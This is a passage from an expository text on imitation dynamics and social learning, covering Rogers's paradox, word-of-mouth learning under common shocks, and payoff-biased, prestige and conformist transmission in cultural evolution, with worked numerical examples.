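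Instead of copying, agents could choose a better reply directly. *Diversity in Schumpeterian Games* (Falniowski and Pliś, 2025) contrasts pairwise proportional imitation with *direct protocols*, such as $\rho_{ij} = [\pi_j-\pi_i]_+$. This switching rate lacks the factor $x_j$, so it doesn't depend on how many agents use $j$. But agents need to know what payoff an unused strategy would give.

A third remedy is for dissatisfied agents to try something at random. They need to know only their own payoff.

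The table compares the remedies, each with a weight of 1% and starting from the even split. In the first row, 1% of copies go wrong. In the second, agents choose directly with a weight of 1% and otherwise use pairwise proportional imitation. In the third, aspirations are uniform between 0 and 1, and 1% of dissatisfied agents who revise pick a random strategy and the rest copy.

| Remedy | C's gain per unit of time while unused | Time until half use C | C's final share |
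|---|---|---|---|
| Copying errors | 0.0017 | 17.6 | 98.2% |
| Direct choice of better replies | 0.0030 | 15.4 | 100% |
| Random trial after dissatisfaction | 0.0017 | 17.5 | 99.6% |

The times are similar because C spreads mostly by copying once it has a few users. The remedies differ more at the end. Direct choice stops when no strategy offers an improvement. Dissatisfied agents experiment less as payoffs rise, while copying errors become more frequent because successful agents attract more copying.

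Random trial is less reliable than it appears in the table. If everyone had a fixed aspiration level of 0.45, all agents would be satisfied at the even split, so nobody would ever try C. Direct choice can also keep slightly inferior strategies in use in games where the strategies' shares never settle.

### How long a rare strategy takes to return

Suppose C has a few users left and agents only copy. With A and B equally common, C's advantage is always 0.3, so its share follows the logistic curve. The time it takes to rise from a share of $z_0$ to one half is

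$$T = \frac{1}{0.3}\,\ln\frac{1-z_0}{z_0}$$

This takes 7.3 units of time from a share of 0.1 and 23.0 from a share of 0.001, so a strategy a hundred times as rare needs only about three times as long. Each further tenfold reduction in the share adds 7.7 units, and the time becomes infinite only at zero. But in a population of 100, a share of 0.001 is a tenth of an agent, so the equation predicts that the strategy will return even though its last user has probably gone.

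The model that Falniowski and Pliś analyze has the same gap between a tiny share and none. Its firms either develop a new product or keep the old technology, and whichever choice is rare pays more than the other. In the paper's numerical example, an innovator earns 1 against another innovator and 6 against a firm that keeps the old technology. The latter earns 2 against an innovator and 4 against a firm like itself. If $x$ is the share of innovators, the replicator equation is

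$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2-3x)$$

Innovators settle at two thirds of the population. They reach 60% after 3.3 units of time if they start at 10%, and after 5.7 if they start at 0.1%. Falniowski and Pliś prove convergence to the mixture for a broad class of protocols in which agents switch only to strategies with higher payoffs, provided that both strategies are in use at the start. They use "imitators" for firms that keep the old technology, so the theorem is about two kinds of firm coexisting and does not cover a population in which some agents copy and others revise their strategies in another way.

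They also add a third strategy, the retaliator, which innovates only against innovators. Under pairwise proportional imitation, innovators then die out from many starting points, leaving retaliators and firms that always keep the old technology, both of which earn 4. A new innovator would earn $1+5y$, where $y$ is the share of firms that always keep the old technology, so it would earn more than the others only if $y$ is above 60%. In a finite population, chance could later raise $y$ above 60%, since the two remaining strategies earn the same. Innovation would then earn more, but no firm would take it up because there would be no innovator left to copy.

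### When a reintroduced strategy doesn't last

Copying can remove a strategy again after it has been brought back. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies groups in which each player either contributes to a common pool or doesn't. The pool is multiplied by a factor $r$ and divided equally among all $N$ players.

With eight players, contributions of 1 and $r=12$, each contribution returns 1.5 to every player, including the contributor, who therefore gains 0.5 by contributing whatever the others do. Each player earns 11 if all contribute and nothing if nobody does. Yet in any mixed group, non-contributors earn exactly 1 more than contributors, because they receive the same share of the pool without contributing. Copiers see this difference and stop contributing, although each player who switches lowers their own payoff.

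Foster and colleagues prove a general limit for rules of this kind. If every non-contributor always earns more than every contributor, and experimentation is equally likely to lead to either action, the long-run average share of contributors is at most one half. This holds under both the Fermi rule and the *Moran process*, in which a random agent copies the action of another agent chosen with probability proportional to its success. The proof compares this population with one in which everybody earns the same. The two actions are interchangeable in that population, so each has an average share of one half. Restoring the real payoffs can only make agents less likely to switch to contributing.

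The limit disappears under *introspection*, where a player compares its current payoff with what it would earn after switching. In the example, a player earns 0.5 more by contributing. With a logistic response and $\beta=2$, players contribute 73% of the time if they don't experiment. Across a large set of parameter combinations, Foster and colleagues found no case where players contributed more than half the time under either copying rule. Under introspection, players did so in 90% of the cases with $r>N$. In the other 10%, $\beta=0$, so players ignore payoffs.

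For $r<N$, contributing lowers a player's own payoff, and introspection also keeps the share of contributors below one half. Introspection helps the group only when individual and collective interests agree and copying keeps players from seeing this.

The paper proves nothing about populations that mix the two kinds of revision, but it reports an exact calculation for eight players, some following the Moran process and the others introspection. With $r>N$, the share of contributors can exceed one half if enough players use introspection. The number required rises when the copiers respond more strongly to payoffs. This suggests that a few players using introspection may not be enough, but this is only one case, and Foster and colleagues leave the general question to later research.

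### Rogers's paradox

So far, losing a strategy has mattered because that strategy was better all along. In a changing environment, a strategy that people rightly abandoned can become the best one again, so somebody has to keep checking whether it has. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, asked what happens when checking lowers an agent's payoff and copying does not.

He imagined a species, the "snerdwump", whose environment has two possible states, each suited to a different behavior. In a simple version, the right behavior has a payoff of 2 and the wrong one 0. Each generation, there is a probability $u$ of a disturbance, after which both states are equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behavior, but learning reduces their payoff by $c$, to $2-c$. Copiers adopt the behavior of a random member of the previous generation without looking at its payoff. Natural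 selection then favors whichever way of learning has the higher payoff.

Let $p$ be the share of copiers. A copied behavior goes back to someone who learned it individually $\tau$ generations ago with probability $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$. With probability $(1-u)^\tau$ no disturbance has occurred since then, and the behavior pays 2. Otherwise it pays 1 on average. A copier's expected payoff is therefore

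$$1 + \sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} p^{\tau-1}(1-p)(1-u)^\tau = 1+\frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

With $u=0.1$ and $c=0.4$, this gives the following payoffs:

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| 83% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Rare copiers do well because they mostly copy individual learners. As they spread, they increasingly copy other copiers, whose information is older. They stop spreading at 83% of the population, where both groups get a payoff of 1.60, the same as everybody got before copying existed. The average payoff would be highest with about 55% copiers, but at that point copiers still do better than individual learners, so they keep spreading.

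This result became known as *Rogers's paradox*, because people usually credit learning from others with much of humanity's success. Rogers wanted to refute the argument that culture must raise average fitness if natural selection produced the capacity for it. He didn't conclude that culture is useless, and he listed what his model left out, including copying successful individuals and improving on what one has copied.

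Copying the successful does not necessarily raise the average payoff. *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning* (2023) notes that a preference for copying the fittest failed to resolve the paradox. In equilibrium, as long as some individual learners remain, copiers must earn the same as they do, and individual learners earn 1.60 regardless of how others copy. Better copying therefore increases the number of copiers but not the average payoff. The average can rise only if copiers do so well that individual learners disappear. Both behaviors must then stay in use among the copiers, or they will have nobody to copy when the environment changes.

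The result is also less strict if learning is harder for some individuals than for others. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies Rogers's model to people who can ask a language model instead of finding things out themselves. Those who find learning hard gain from copying, while those who still learn for themselves get the same payoff as before, so the average payoff rises.

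### Copying first and checking afterwards

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a strategy in which an agent copies first and learns individually only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure individual learning. It is also evolutionarily stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning.

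In the example, suppose everyone is a critical learner and can recognize a wrong behavior without losing any payoff. Everyone then ends each generation with the right behavior. Half of all disturbances leave the environment as it was, so it changes state with probability 0.05. Agents therefore need to learn only 5% of the time. Learning lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4, so the average payoff is 1.98 instead of 1.60.

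If checking has a cost, pure copiers may live off those who check. Le derives the conditions under which checkers persist. Applied to the example, they give three outcomes:

| Cost of checking | Who remains | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Critical learners only | 1.98 minus the cost |
| 0.20 | One third critical learners, two thirds copiers | 1.75 |
| 0.32 or more | Individual learners and copiers | 1.60 |

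In the middle case, copiers still spread until they earn no more than the others, as in Rogers's model. The average payoff is higher because critical learners avoid the loss in payoff from learning whenever the copied behavior still works.

The solution depends on agents noticing that a behavior is wrong without already knowing the right one. A farmer can see that a crop has failed, but may not be able to tell from a mediocre harvest that another crop would have done better. Similarly, at the even split between A and B, agents who expected no more than 0.5 would see nothing wrong with what they had copied.

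Where agents live and whom they copy can also change the result. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. In some simulations, pure copying spread even though it reduced average fitness below that of individual learners, a worse outcome than in Rogers's model. Critical learning often prevented this, but under some conditions pure copiers still displaced the critical learners.

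## What do copiers learn from noisy results and hearsay?

A farmer with a poor harvest may have planted the wrong crop or just had bad luck. If the farmer's pump broke, asking neighbors who planted the same crop will show that it is fine. But if a dry summer hurt everyone who planted it, the neighbors' results are misleading in the same way as the farmer's own.

In a large population, individual luck averages out across the users of a strategy, but a shock common to all of them does not. Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation comes from individual luck, the average result of 10,000 users has a standard deviation of only 0.005. If it comes from a common shock, the average varies as much as a single result. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, point out that the usual argument for the replicator equation relies on the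 law of large numbers, so it covers only individual luck. Common shocks average out only over time, so agents who look only at the latest results can't average them out.

### Popularity as a substitute for memory

Ellison and Fudenberg (1993), in *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning*, study agents of this kind choosing between two technologies, A and B. In the simplest version, B's payoff exceeds A's by $\theta + \varepsilon$ in each period, where $\theta$ is B's lasting advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a common shock, uniformly distributed between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. A fraction $\alpha$ of agents revise their choice each period, and each sees both technologies' payoffs from the previous period.

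If agents who revise adopt whichever option did better, they choose B with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta/2\sigma$. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 60%. Everyone who revises in a given period makes the same choice, so B's share keeps fluctuating around 60% however large the population is.

Agents could do better by also looking at how popular each technology is. B's share $x$ is a weighted average of past choices, and those choices depended on past results. If 10% of agents revise each period, the share mostly reflects the last ten periods or so. Suppose, then, that agents adopt B only if its latest lead exceeds $m(1-2x)$, where $m$ is the weight on popularity. When B is rare it now needs a clear lead, and when it is common it can fall somewhat behind and still be chosen. The probability that revising agents choose B becomes

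$$p(x) = \frac12 + \frac{\theta + m(2x-1)}{2\sigma}$$

or 0 or 1 where the formula goes outside that range. For $m = \sigma$ this is simply $x + \theta/2\sigma$. The probability of choosing B is then always a little higher than B's current share, so the share rises on average. Once it reaches $1 - \theta/2\sigma$, or 90% in the example, no shock is large enough to make anyone choose A, and the whole population ends up using B.

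| Weight $m$ | Chance of choosing B when 10% use it | Chance of choosing B when 90% use it | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | B's share fluctuates around 60% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 84% | B's share fluctuates around 75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | Everyone uses B |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | Everyone uses B or everyone uses A |

If agents give popularity too little weight, a bad period for B can always send some of them back to A. The population can get stuck on A if they give it too much, because even B's best possible result can't make up for its unpopularity. By the formula, B is certain to take over if the weight $m$ is between $\sigma - \theta$ and $\sigma + \theta$. Agents don't know $\theta$, but $m = \sigma$ is always in this range, so they only need to know how large the shocks are.

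That result depends on the shocks being uniformly distributed. If they were normally distributed, an extreme shock could reverse any lead, and no weight would make the population settle permanently.

Popularity weighting also slows the adoption of something new. If B starts with 10% of the population and 10% of agents revise each period, it takes about 80 periods on average to reach the 90% share at which its success is certain. Without popularity weighting, B's average share would reach 50% after about 15 periods, though it would never get much further.

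Ellison and Fudenberg also consider the case where each technology is better for some agents, which makes popularity a less useful guide. For example, an agent might do better with A by 0.1 on average while 70% of the population uses B. With $m = 0.5$, this agent chooses B 60% of the time, compared with 40% if it ignored popularity.

### Asking two people or ten

In the model so far, agents know how both technologies did and how many people use each, but people often know only what a few acquaintances tell them. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 1995), each revising agent asks $N$ randomly chosen others which technology they use and how well it did, then adopts the technology with the best average result among their answers. The agent ignores its own result, so if everyone it asks uses the same technology, it adopts that one.

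One might expect agents who ask more people to choose better. But suppose all luck is common, so that in 60% of periods B does better for all its users, and in the rest A does. Asking more people then reveals nothing more about the technologies, because users of the same technology all report the same result. If few agents revise in each period, B's share follows

$$\dot{x} = x^N + 0.6\,\bigl(1 - x^N - (1-x)^N\bigr) - x$$

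The first term stands for agents who hear only from B-users, and the second for agents who hear from users of both and choose B. The table shows where the share settles if both technologies are in use at the start.

| People asked | Long-run share of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wherever it started |
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 10 | 60% |

To see why small samples produce agreement, suppose nearly everyone uses B and a small share $y$ uses A. An agent who asks $N$ people finds an A-user with probability about $Ny$, and then chooses A 40% of the time. A therefore gains users if $0.4N$ exceeds 1. If agents ask two people, $0.4N$ is 0.8 and A dies out, but if they ask three, it is 1.2 and A survives. If B did better in 90% of periods, $0.4N$ would become $0.1N$, and agents could ask up to nine people and still all end up using B.

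An agent whose acquaintances all use B ignores the latest results, so asking only a few people has an effect similar to giving weight to popularity. When 90% of the population uses B, 82% of agents who ask two people hear about only one technology, compared with 35% of those who ask ten. Agents who ask ten people usually hear about both and choose based on the last period's results. They therefore choose almost as they would with $m = 0$ in the earlier model, and B's share again stays near 60%.

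This argument applies to common shocks. If luck instead varies from user to user, a larger sample makes the comparison more reliable, at least when both technologies have enough users for their averages to be informative.

### When shocks outweigh a better payoff

Asking two people doesn't guarantee agreement on the better technology if many agents revise at once. If $N=2$ and a fraction $\gamma$ of agents revise each period, B's share $x$ rises by $\gamma x(1-x)$ in a good period and falls by the same amount in a bad one. While B is rare, a good period multiplies its share by about $1+\gamma$ and a bad one by about $1-\gamma$, so one of each shrinks the share by a factor of about $1-\gamma^2$. B has more good periods than bad ones, but not enough to offset this loss if $\gamma$ is above about 39%. The population can then settle on A even though B is better.

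For $N=2$, the average path is the replicator equation, and Mertikopoulos and Viossat analyze what common shocks do to that equation in general. Their agents imitate success or use pairwise proportional imitation, and respond to current payoffs that include the shocks. With two strategies, where B's payoff is higher by $d$ on average, B's share follows

$$dX = X(1-X)\,\bigl(d\;dt + s\;dW\bigr)$$

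The term $dW$ is a random change with mean zero and variance $dt$, and $s^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two strategies' shocks. While B is rare, the logarithm of its share changes at an average rate of $d - s^2/2$. The subtracted $s^2/2$ is the continuous-time version of the loss from one good and one bad period.

So a population in which everyone uses A is stable if

$$d < \frac{s^2}{2}$$

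In a *strict equilibrium*, everyone uses the same strategy and any other would earn a strictly lower payoff. If all-A is a strict equilibrium, $d$ is negative there, and the condition holds however large the shocks are. A population therefore converges to a strict equilibrium with probability arbitrarily close to one if it starts close enough to it.

But the condition can also hold when $d$ is positive, so strong shocks make some non-equilibrium states stable. A strictly dominated strategy will disappear if its disadvantage is greater than $s^2/2$ in every population state. If the disadvantage is smaller, it may take over.

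For example, suppose B's expected payoff is always 0.1 higher and $s^2$ is 0.4. The payoff difference accumulated over one unit of time then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.63. Solving the equation for the probability that B takes over gives 82% if half the population uses it at the start and 40% if only a tenth does. Otherwise, everyone ends up with the dominated strategy. If the two strategies had the same expected payoff, the probability that B takes over would equal its initial share, which is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second.

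Common shocks also make copying and reproduction behave differently, though both lead to the same replicator equation without such shocks. In a biological model by Fudenberg and Harris, the shocks affect how fast each type multiplies. A type that grows by 50% in a good year and shrinks by 50% in a bad one loses a quarter of its members over the two years, while a type with steady numbers loses none. So if two types have the same expected payoff, the one with the larger shocks dies out. Among copiers, one strategy gains exactly the users the other loses. Either may take over, and having the larger shocks doesn't change a strategy's odds.

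Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated strategies disappear at any noise level if agents copy strategies according to each strategy's total payoff since the start. This works because the average lead of a better strategy grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. In the example, B's accumulated lead after 400 units of time is 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Agents who can't remember that far back would need records of past payoffs.

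### Drawing conclusions from who uses what

When the agents in Ellison and Fudenberg's word-of-mouth model hear about both technologies, they compare only average payoffs and ignore how many people use each one. But if nine out of ten acquaintances use B, that is also evidence about B. Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), in *Word-of-mouth learning*, study what happens when people interpret this evidence correctly. In their model, newcomers replace part of the population in each period and make one permanent choice after asking $N$ others. One technology is better for everybody, and luck affects each person separately.

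Suppose newcomers know that B's share would be 80% by now if B were better, and 20% if A were. One of them asks three people and finds two B-users and one A-user. If both technologies were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favor of B are now

$$\frac{0.8^2 \times 0.2}{0.2^2 \times 0.8} = 4$$

The newcomer should choose A only if the reported payoffs are more than four times as likely when A is better. Once the two possible shares are 99% and 1%, the same sample gives odds of 99 to 1, so the newcomer needs much stronger evidence to choose the rarer technology. Careful newcomers can therefore reach agreement where people who only compare averages would stay divided.

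Banerjee and Fudenberg prove that everyone ends up with the same technology if each newcomer asks at least two people, the sample is representative and reported payoffs carry any information. They reason that a newcomer who copies the first person asked can expect the current average payoff, while one who uses the rest of the sample well can expect more, so the average keeps rising until only one technology is left.

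Everyone will agree on the better technology from every starting point if two more conditions hold: newcomers know how popular B would have been at the start if it were better and if it were worse, and payoff reports are sometimes strong enough to overturn their initial beliefs. If newcomers are unsure how initial popularity depends on quality, perhaps because early adopters may simply have liked novelty, everyone may agree on the worse technology. How informative the reports can be limits the probability of this outcome. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and the most informative reports are nine times as likely when one technology is better as when the other is, the probability is at most 10%.

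Asking one person isn't enough. If a single report is too weak to outweigh what that person's choice of technology already suggests, all newcomers copy whomever they ask, and the shares stop changing while both technologies are still in use. When newcomers ask two or more people, some find a user of each technology and have to go by the payoffs, which brings new information into the population.

Banerjee and Fudenberg think this is also why their result is more favorable than those of earlier models of *information cascades*. In a cascade, people see the same long record of earlier choices and sensibly follow it, so their own information stays hidden from others and they may all follow a mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on such models.

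The newcomers have to work out what the shares would be in each possible case, which requires them to know a great deal. Banerjee and Fudenberg don't consider the simpler rule implausible just because better-informed people would reject it.

### Hearing only from those who did well

All these results assume that people hear from a representative sample. Suppose a magazine always interviews one user of each technology. The number of users interviewed then doesn't depend on how popular each technology is. If 60% of readers conclude from the two interviews that B is better, B's share stays at 60% indefinitely.

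Failures are often harder to find than successes, because firms close and people don't like to talk about their losses. Take the earlier example of a safe strategy that always pays 0.3 and a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The risky strategy is worse, with an expected payoff of 0.2. Its users know when they have failed, but nobody else hears about it. When a share $x$ of the population uses it, the share of risky users among those who can be heard from is

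$$v = \frac{0.2x}{1-0.8x}$$

Suppose that every agent hears from ten others each round and imitates the best average, this time counting its own result. Every risky user it hears from got 1, so one such report is enough to make it choose the risky strategy, even if it has just failed with that strategy itself. Only agents who neither won nor heard from a winner choose the safe one, so the next share is

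$$x' = 1-(1-0.2x)(1-v)^{10}$$

The risky strategy's share rises from 10% to 21%, 44%, 78% and more than 99% over four rounds. The average payoff falls from 0.29 to 0.2. When failures were visible, the same rule left the risky strategy with 31% of the population.

Pairwise proportional imitation avoids this mistake. Safe users would never have copied a failed risky user anyway, so they lose nothing by not hearing from one. The switching probabilities are the same as before, 0.7 for a safe user who meets a winner and 0.3 for a failed risky user who meets a safe one. The change in the risky strategy's share is therefore

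$$\frac{x(1-x)}{1-0.8x}\,(0.2\times0.7 - 0.8\times0.3) = -0.1\,\frac{x(1-x)}{1-0.8x}$$

The safe strategy spreads faster than it would if all results were visible, because agents no longer use up observations on failures. The bias comes from treating the survivors' average as the strategy's average. The number of survivors still contains the missing information, and a rule that responds to each meeting separately uses it.

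A biased sample sometimes helps. Suppose that technology B satisfies 60% of its users and technology A satisfies 40%, and that only satisfied users talk. People who copy the first person they hear from are 1.5 times as likely to hear from a given B-user as from a given A-user. If everyone chooses anew each round, the odds of B grow by half each time, and its share goes from 10% to over 90% in 11 rounds. With a representative sample, this rule would leave the shares unchanged. Banerjee and Fudenberg prove that a population of careful newcomers converges to the better technology from any starting point if its users are always overrepresented in this way.

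Complaints can have the opposite effect. Banerjee and Fudenberg quote a marketing book's claim that a satisfied customer tells three people and a dissatisfied one tells ten. Each B-user would reach $0.6\times3 + 0.4\times10 = 5.8$ people on average, and each A-user 7.2. People who hear which technology others use but ignore their opinions of it would hear about A more often per user, because A disappoints more of its users. If they copied the first person they heard from, the odds of B would fall by about 19% each round.

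## How does cultural evolution describe learning from the successful?

Researchers in *cultural evolution* study how practices and beliefs change as people learn from one another. Boyd and Richerson laid much of the groundwork in 1985 with *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Researchers usually call competing strategies variants, and they call learning from others transmission. Transmission is *unbiased* if people copy someone at random and *payoff-biased* if they learn more readily from those who succeed.

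Suppose there are two variants, a share $x$ of people use the first, and everyone meets one random role model in each period. If $B$ is the probability of switching to the first variant after meeting one of its users, minus the probability of switching in the opposite direction, then

$$x' = x + x(1-x)\,B$$

Now let the bias be linear in payoffs, $B = k(\pi_1-\pi_2)$. Since $(1-x)(\pi_1-\pi_2) = \pi_1 - \bar{\pi}$, the recursion becomes

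$$x' = x + k\,x\,(\pi_1-\bar{\pi})$$

This is the discrete replicator equation that Schlag derived from proportional imitation.

Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, uses the recursion with a constant $B$, which produces an S-shaped adoption curve. If people instead evaluate an innovation only by their own trials, adoption is fastest at the start, when most people have yet to switch, so the curve isn't S-shaped. Since most adoption curves in a literature of over 3,000 studies are S-shaped, Henrich concludes that people mostly adopt innovations by biased transmission. His argument assumes that an innovation's payoff doesn't depend on how many people use it. That assumption fails in the game of the two standards, where agents who copied nobody also produced an S-curve.

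### When cultural success and biological fitness differ

A variant's cultural success depends on how many people adopt it, while its biological fitness depends on how many children its users have. The two coincide if children learn only from their parents, but can diverge once people also learn from others, because someone without children can still have many imitators. In an article in *Zygon*, Boyd and Richerson draw cultural and genetic fitness as separate curves over the same trait, with peaks at different values.

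For example, suppose that long training raises people's income but leaves them with 10% fewer children. Among those who learn outside the family, the higher income gives long training a 20% advantage. If a fraction $v$ of learning is from parents, long training spreads roughly when

$$-0.1\,v + 0.2\,(1-v) > 0$$

The trait therefore spreads if people learn from their parents less than two thirds of the time, even though it lowers biological fitness. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* discusses the historical shift to smaller families in its chapter on conflicts between cultural spread and biological fitness.

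### Prestige and conformity

Under *prestige-biased transmission*, people copy those whom others respect. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that natural selection first favored learners who could identify successful role models. These learners then evolved a tendency to defer to their role models, because deference gained them time with the role models. A newcomer can see who receives deference without knowing anyone's results, but can learn little from prestige about which of a person's habits caused the success. Henrich gives the example that Americans will use a cologne if the basketball player Michael Jordan does. In the replicator equation, prestige takes the place of payoff, so a variant spreads if its users have more prestige than average.

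*Conformist transmission* means adopting the majority's variant more often than its share would imply. Suppose 60% of a group use a variant. Someone who copies at random adopts it 60% of the time, while someone who asks three people and follows the majority adopts it 64.8% of the time. If only 10% use it, the random copier adopts it 10% of the time and the majority follower 2.8% of the time.

Henrich adds conformity to the recursion by setting

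$$B = (1-a)\,b + a\,(2x-1)$$

where $b$ is the bias due to payoff or prestige and $a$ is the weight on conformity. With $a=1$, this is the rule of asking three people. The table shows what happens to a better variant with $b=0.1$ when $a=0.2$.

| Share using the better variant | Payoff part of $B$ | Conformist part of $B$ | Change in share per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | −0.16 | −0.7 points |
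| 30% | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0 | +2.0 points |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.16 | +2.2 points |

The better variant disappears unless more than 30% of people already use it. In general, the threshold is

$$\hat{x} = \frac12 - \frac{(1-a)\,b}{2a}$$

A variant can spread from a tiny share only if $b$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when $a=0.2$. When $a=0.5$, $b$ would have to exceed 1, the largest possible bias, so no new variant could spread. The conformist term has the same form as Ellison and Fudenberg's popularity weight.

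Some agencies pay people to adopt an innovation until it spreads without payments, which often happens once 20% to 30% of potential users have adopted it. Henrich sees this as support for conformity, but such thresholds can also arise without conformity, as in the game of the two standards.

He also attributes slow starts to conformity. In two Iowa farming communities, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of farmers and only six more to reach 99%. But a constant bias can also fit both figures. With $B=0.8$ and one round of copying a year, the share rises from 20% to 99% in six years, and running the same recursion back nine years from 20% gives a share of about 0.1%. Conformity is needed to explain the figures only if the initial share of adopters was larger than that.

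Weak conformity can also preserve a practice that payoff-biased copying alone would eliminate. In Henrich and Boyd (2001), *Why People Punish Defectors*, people can contribute to a common good and then pay to punish those who didn't. If everyone intends to contribute, punishers lose only a little, because they punish only occasional mistakes. With a mistake rate of $e$, conformity preserves punishment if its weight exceeds approximately

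$$a \approx e \times \frac{\text{cost of punishing}}{\text{cost of being punished}}$$

If punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the punished person's by 3, and people make mistakes 3% of the time, a conformity weight of about 1% is enough. Without punishment, the weight would have to be above one half to keep people contributing. This explains how punishment persists once it is common, but not how it becomes common.

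### Which way of learning does best?

Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland (2009), in *The evolution of social learning rules*, compare ways of learning in a changing environment, as in the model behind Rogers's paradox. Individual learners always acquire a useful behavior, which is worth $b$, at a cost of $c_A$. Social learners copy the previous generation at a lower cost, $c_S$, but a copied behavior is out of date with probability $e$. If social learners copy a behavior correctly with probability $s$, they can spread among individual learners when

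$$c_A - c_S > b\,\bigl[1 - s(1-e)\bigr]$$

The left side is the cost they save, and the right side is their expected loss from not having the useful behavior. Kendal and colleagues model payoff bias by setting $s=b$, with $b$ at most 1, so people copy a more valuable behavior more reliably. The table uses their cost difference of 0.26 and gives the rate of environmental change below which social learners can spread.

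| Value of the behavior | Payoff-biased learners | Unbiased learners who copy correctly half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 26% | Cannot spread |

Payoff-biased learners tolerate the least change when the behavior has an intermediate value, because failing to copy a behavior matters little when it is worth little, and they rarely fail to copy one that is worth a lot. They do better than unbiased learners if $b$ is greater than the unbiased learners' $s$. This model has only one useful behavior, so it doesn't test how well payoff-biased learners choose between two useful behaviors.

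Kendal and colleagues also let conformists compete with anti-conformists, who favor the minority's behavior. Conformists win if the useful behavior is in the majority when social and individual learners do equally well. With unbiased copying, its share at that point is

$$\frac{b-(c_A-c_S)}{b\,(1-e)}$$

For $b=0.2$ and a cost difference of 0.145, 61% of people have the useful behavior when the environment changes 55% of the time, so conformists win. When it changes 35% of the time, only 42% do, and anti-conformists win. Conformity does worse in the more stable environment because slower change makes copying more attractive, so fewer people learn for themselves and the useful behavior becomes rarer. When change is rare enough, either type can completely replace individual learners and have a higher average payoff than they did, which avoids Rogers's paradox.

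Copying at random can do better than copying the successful. Baldini (2012), in *Success-biased social learning*, finds that success bias favors rare variants, so it does worse than random copying when payoffs are at least mildly noisy and the best variant is common. For example, suppose 90% of people use the better variant, and each learner samples five people and chooses the variant with the higher average payoff in that sample. About 41% of samples include both variants. If noise makes the worse variant look better in 40% of those samples, about 16% of learners choose it, compared with 10% under random copying.

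If only 10% of people used the better variant, the same rule would lead about 25% of learners to choose it, compared with 10% under random copying. So success bias is most useful for spreading good variants that are still rare. *Two success-biased social learning strategies* (Baldini, 2013) finds that success bias fails to replace random copying when the environment is relatively stable or selection is fairly weak. In the same paper, both comparing averages and imitating the most successful person do worse than random copying under some conditions. Proportional imitation doesn't have this problem, since it is an improving rule in Schlag's sense.

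Whether payoff bias evolves also depends on how the environment varies. *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs* summarizes earlier theory as favoring payoff bias when conditions change over time. When conditions differ from place to place, payoff bias evolves only if it is no more costly than conformity. This is probably because newcomers to a place with stable conditions can follow the local majority, whereas after a recent change the majority's behavior may be out of date.

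### Why useless traits can spread

People who copy a successful person may also copy habits that had nothing to do with the success. The replicator equation shows how fast such habits spread. Treat each combination of traits as one strategy, and let $z_i$ be the value of some trait among users of strategy $i$, for example 1 if they wear a charm and 0 if they don't. The population average is $\bar{z} = \sum_i x_i z_i$, so

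$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{d\bar{z}}{dt} &= \sum_i \dot{x}_i z_i = \sum_i x_i(\pi_i-\bar{\pi})z_i\\
&= \sum_i x_i\pi_i z_i - \bar{\pi}\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(\pi,z)
\end{aligned}$$

The average of any trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with payoff, whether or not the trait affects payoffs. If the trait is payoff itself and each strategy's payoff is fixed, this covariance is the variance of payoffs, so the average payoff never falls.

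Suppose a better fishing net raises a fisher's payoff from 0.5 to 1, and wearing a charm lowers it by 0.1. By chance, most early users of the better net wear the charm.

| Net | Charm | Payoff | Share of fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Yes | 0.9 | 16% |
| Better | No | 1.0 | 4% |
| Old | Yes | 0.4 | 8% |
| Old | No | 0.5 | 72% |

The 24% who wear the charm earn 0.733 on average, while the whole population earns 0.576. The covariance is $0.24 \times (0.733-0.576) \approx 0.038$, so the charm's share grows by 3.8 percentage points per unit of time even though the charm is harmful. If fishers always copy both traits together, the charm's share peaks at about 58% after 8.5 units of time. It then declines because fishers who use the better net without the charm earn the most, but it stays above 24% until about time 25.

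If the charm had no effect on payoffs, it would settle permanently at 80%, its share among the first users of the better net. If all of those users had worn it, even the harmful charm would spread to everyone, because nobody could copy the better net without also copying the charm.

### Copying traits separately

To see what changes if fishers copy the traits separately, split the covariance into the effects of the net and the charm. Writing $T$ for the better net and $C$ for the charm, each equal to 1 for its users and 0 for others,

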